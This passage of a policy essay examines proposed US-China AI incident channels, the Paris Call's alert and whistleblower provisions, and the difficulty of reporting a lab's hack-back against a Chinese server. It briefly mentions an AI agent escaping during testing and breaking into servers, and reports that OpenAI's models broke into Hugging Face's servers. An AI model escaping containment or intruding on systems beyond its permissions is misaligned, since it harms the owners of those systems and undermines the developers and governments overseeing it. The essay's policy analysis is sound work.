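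After the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council kept "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although China's one-page statement gave few details (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The military memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if Beijing suspected Cyber Command of an intrusion.

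The US-China AI alert channel was still under development on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. They had promised another round of talks in November but had not announced a date. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

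Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but doesn't explain what these would be. Trump said the two had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm encounter that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

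Even a finished channel might not cover a lab's hack-back. As Bessent described it, each government would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own country's models. That would include a break-in by an AI agent that escaped during testing, but probably not one by engineers using ordinary tools. Because the channel connects governments, the lab would also have to tell Washington first, which raises the problem of approval again.

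Giving China advance notice of a deliberate operation makes little sense. If the Chinese government had sponsored the theft, its hackers would move the files before the lab could reach them. If it had not, Chinese officials would learn that an American company was about to break into a server in their country, and that Washington had allowed it.

A message sent after an intrusion could do more good, especially if the intrusion was an accident. Chinese officials would discount a bare denial, but would have more reason to believe a message that gave the times of the intrusion, the addresses it came from, the files it touched and the software flaw it used, because they could check these against their own server's records. An intelligence agency would be very reluctant to reveal its methods this way. A lab would be too, and if the break-in had been deliberate, it would also be confessing to a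 crime.

The choice of messenger might weaken the effect. On September 8, the day of the distillation advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", the Associated Press reported. Chinese officials might wonder how closely he would examine an American lab's conduct before vouching for it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even these.

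Contacts on hacking itself seem no better. In his reply to the domain seizures, Lin urged the United States to handle cybersecurity risks "through dialogue and consultation on an equal footing", which suggests that Beijing does not think it has such a dialogue now.

### Incident alerts under the Paris Call

The signatories of the Paris Call also called rapid alert systems "essential" but did not create one. They recognized the value of sharing timely information between companies, between governments, or between the two about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. They recognized only the value of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help and what its scope could be, and they set no deadline. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

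The list of signatories limits how useful these arrangements would be in a dispute between Washington and Beijing. Nine governments signed, including France, Britain and Japan, along with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and xAI did not. If Anthropic reported an incident under these arrangements, it could tell Paris or London, which might pass the news on to Beijing. A European government would be a more neutral messenger than the US Treasury, but it would have to rely on the company's account unless it could inspect the records itself.

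Hugging Face also signed, a few months after OpenAI's models broke into its servers. Both were private companies in friendly countries, and they could settle the facts between themselves. A Chinese company that found an American model on its servers would have no comparable arrangement with the lab.

The governments that signed the Paris Call also promised secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, who raise concerns about systemic risks. For a rival state, the best witness would be an employee who knew that a lab had secretly hacked a foreign server, or that an agency had asked it to. But the United States did not sign, so it has made no such promise under the Call to the staff of American labs.
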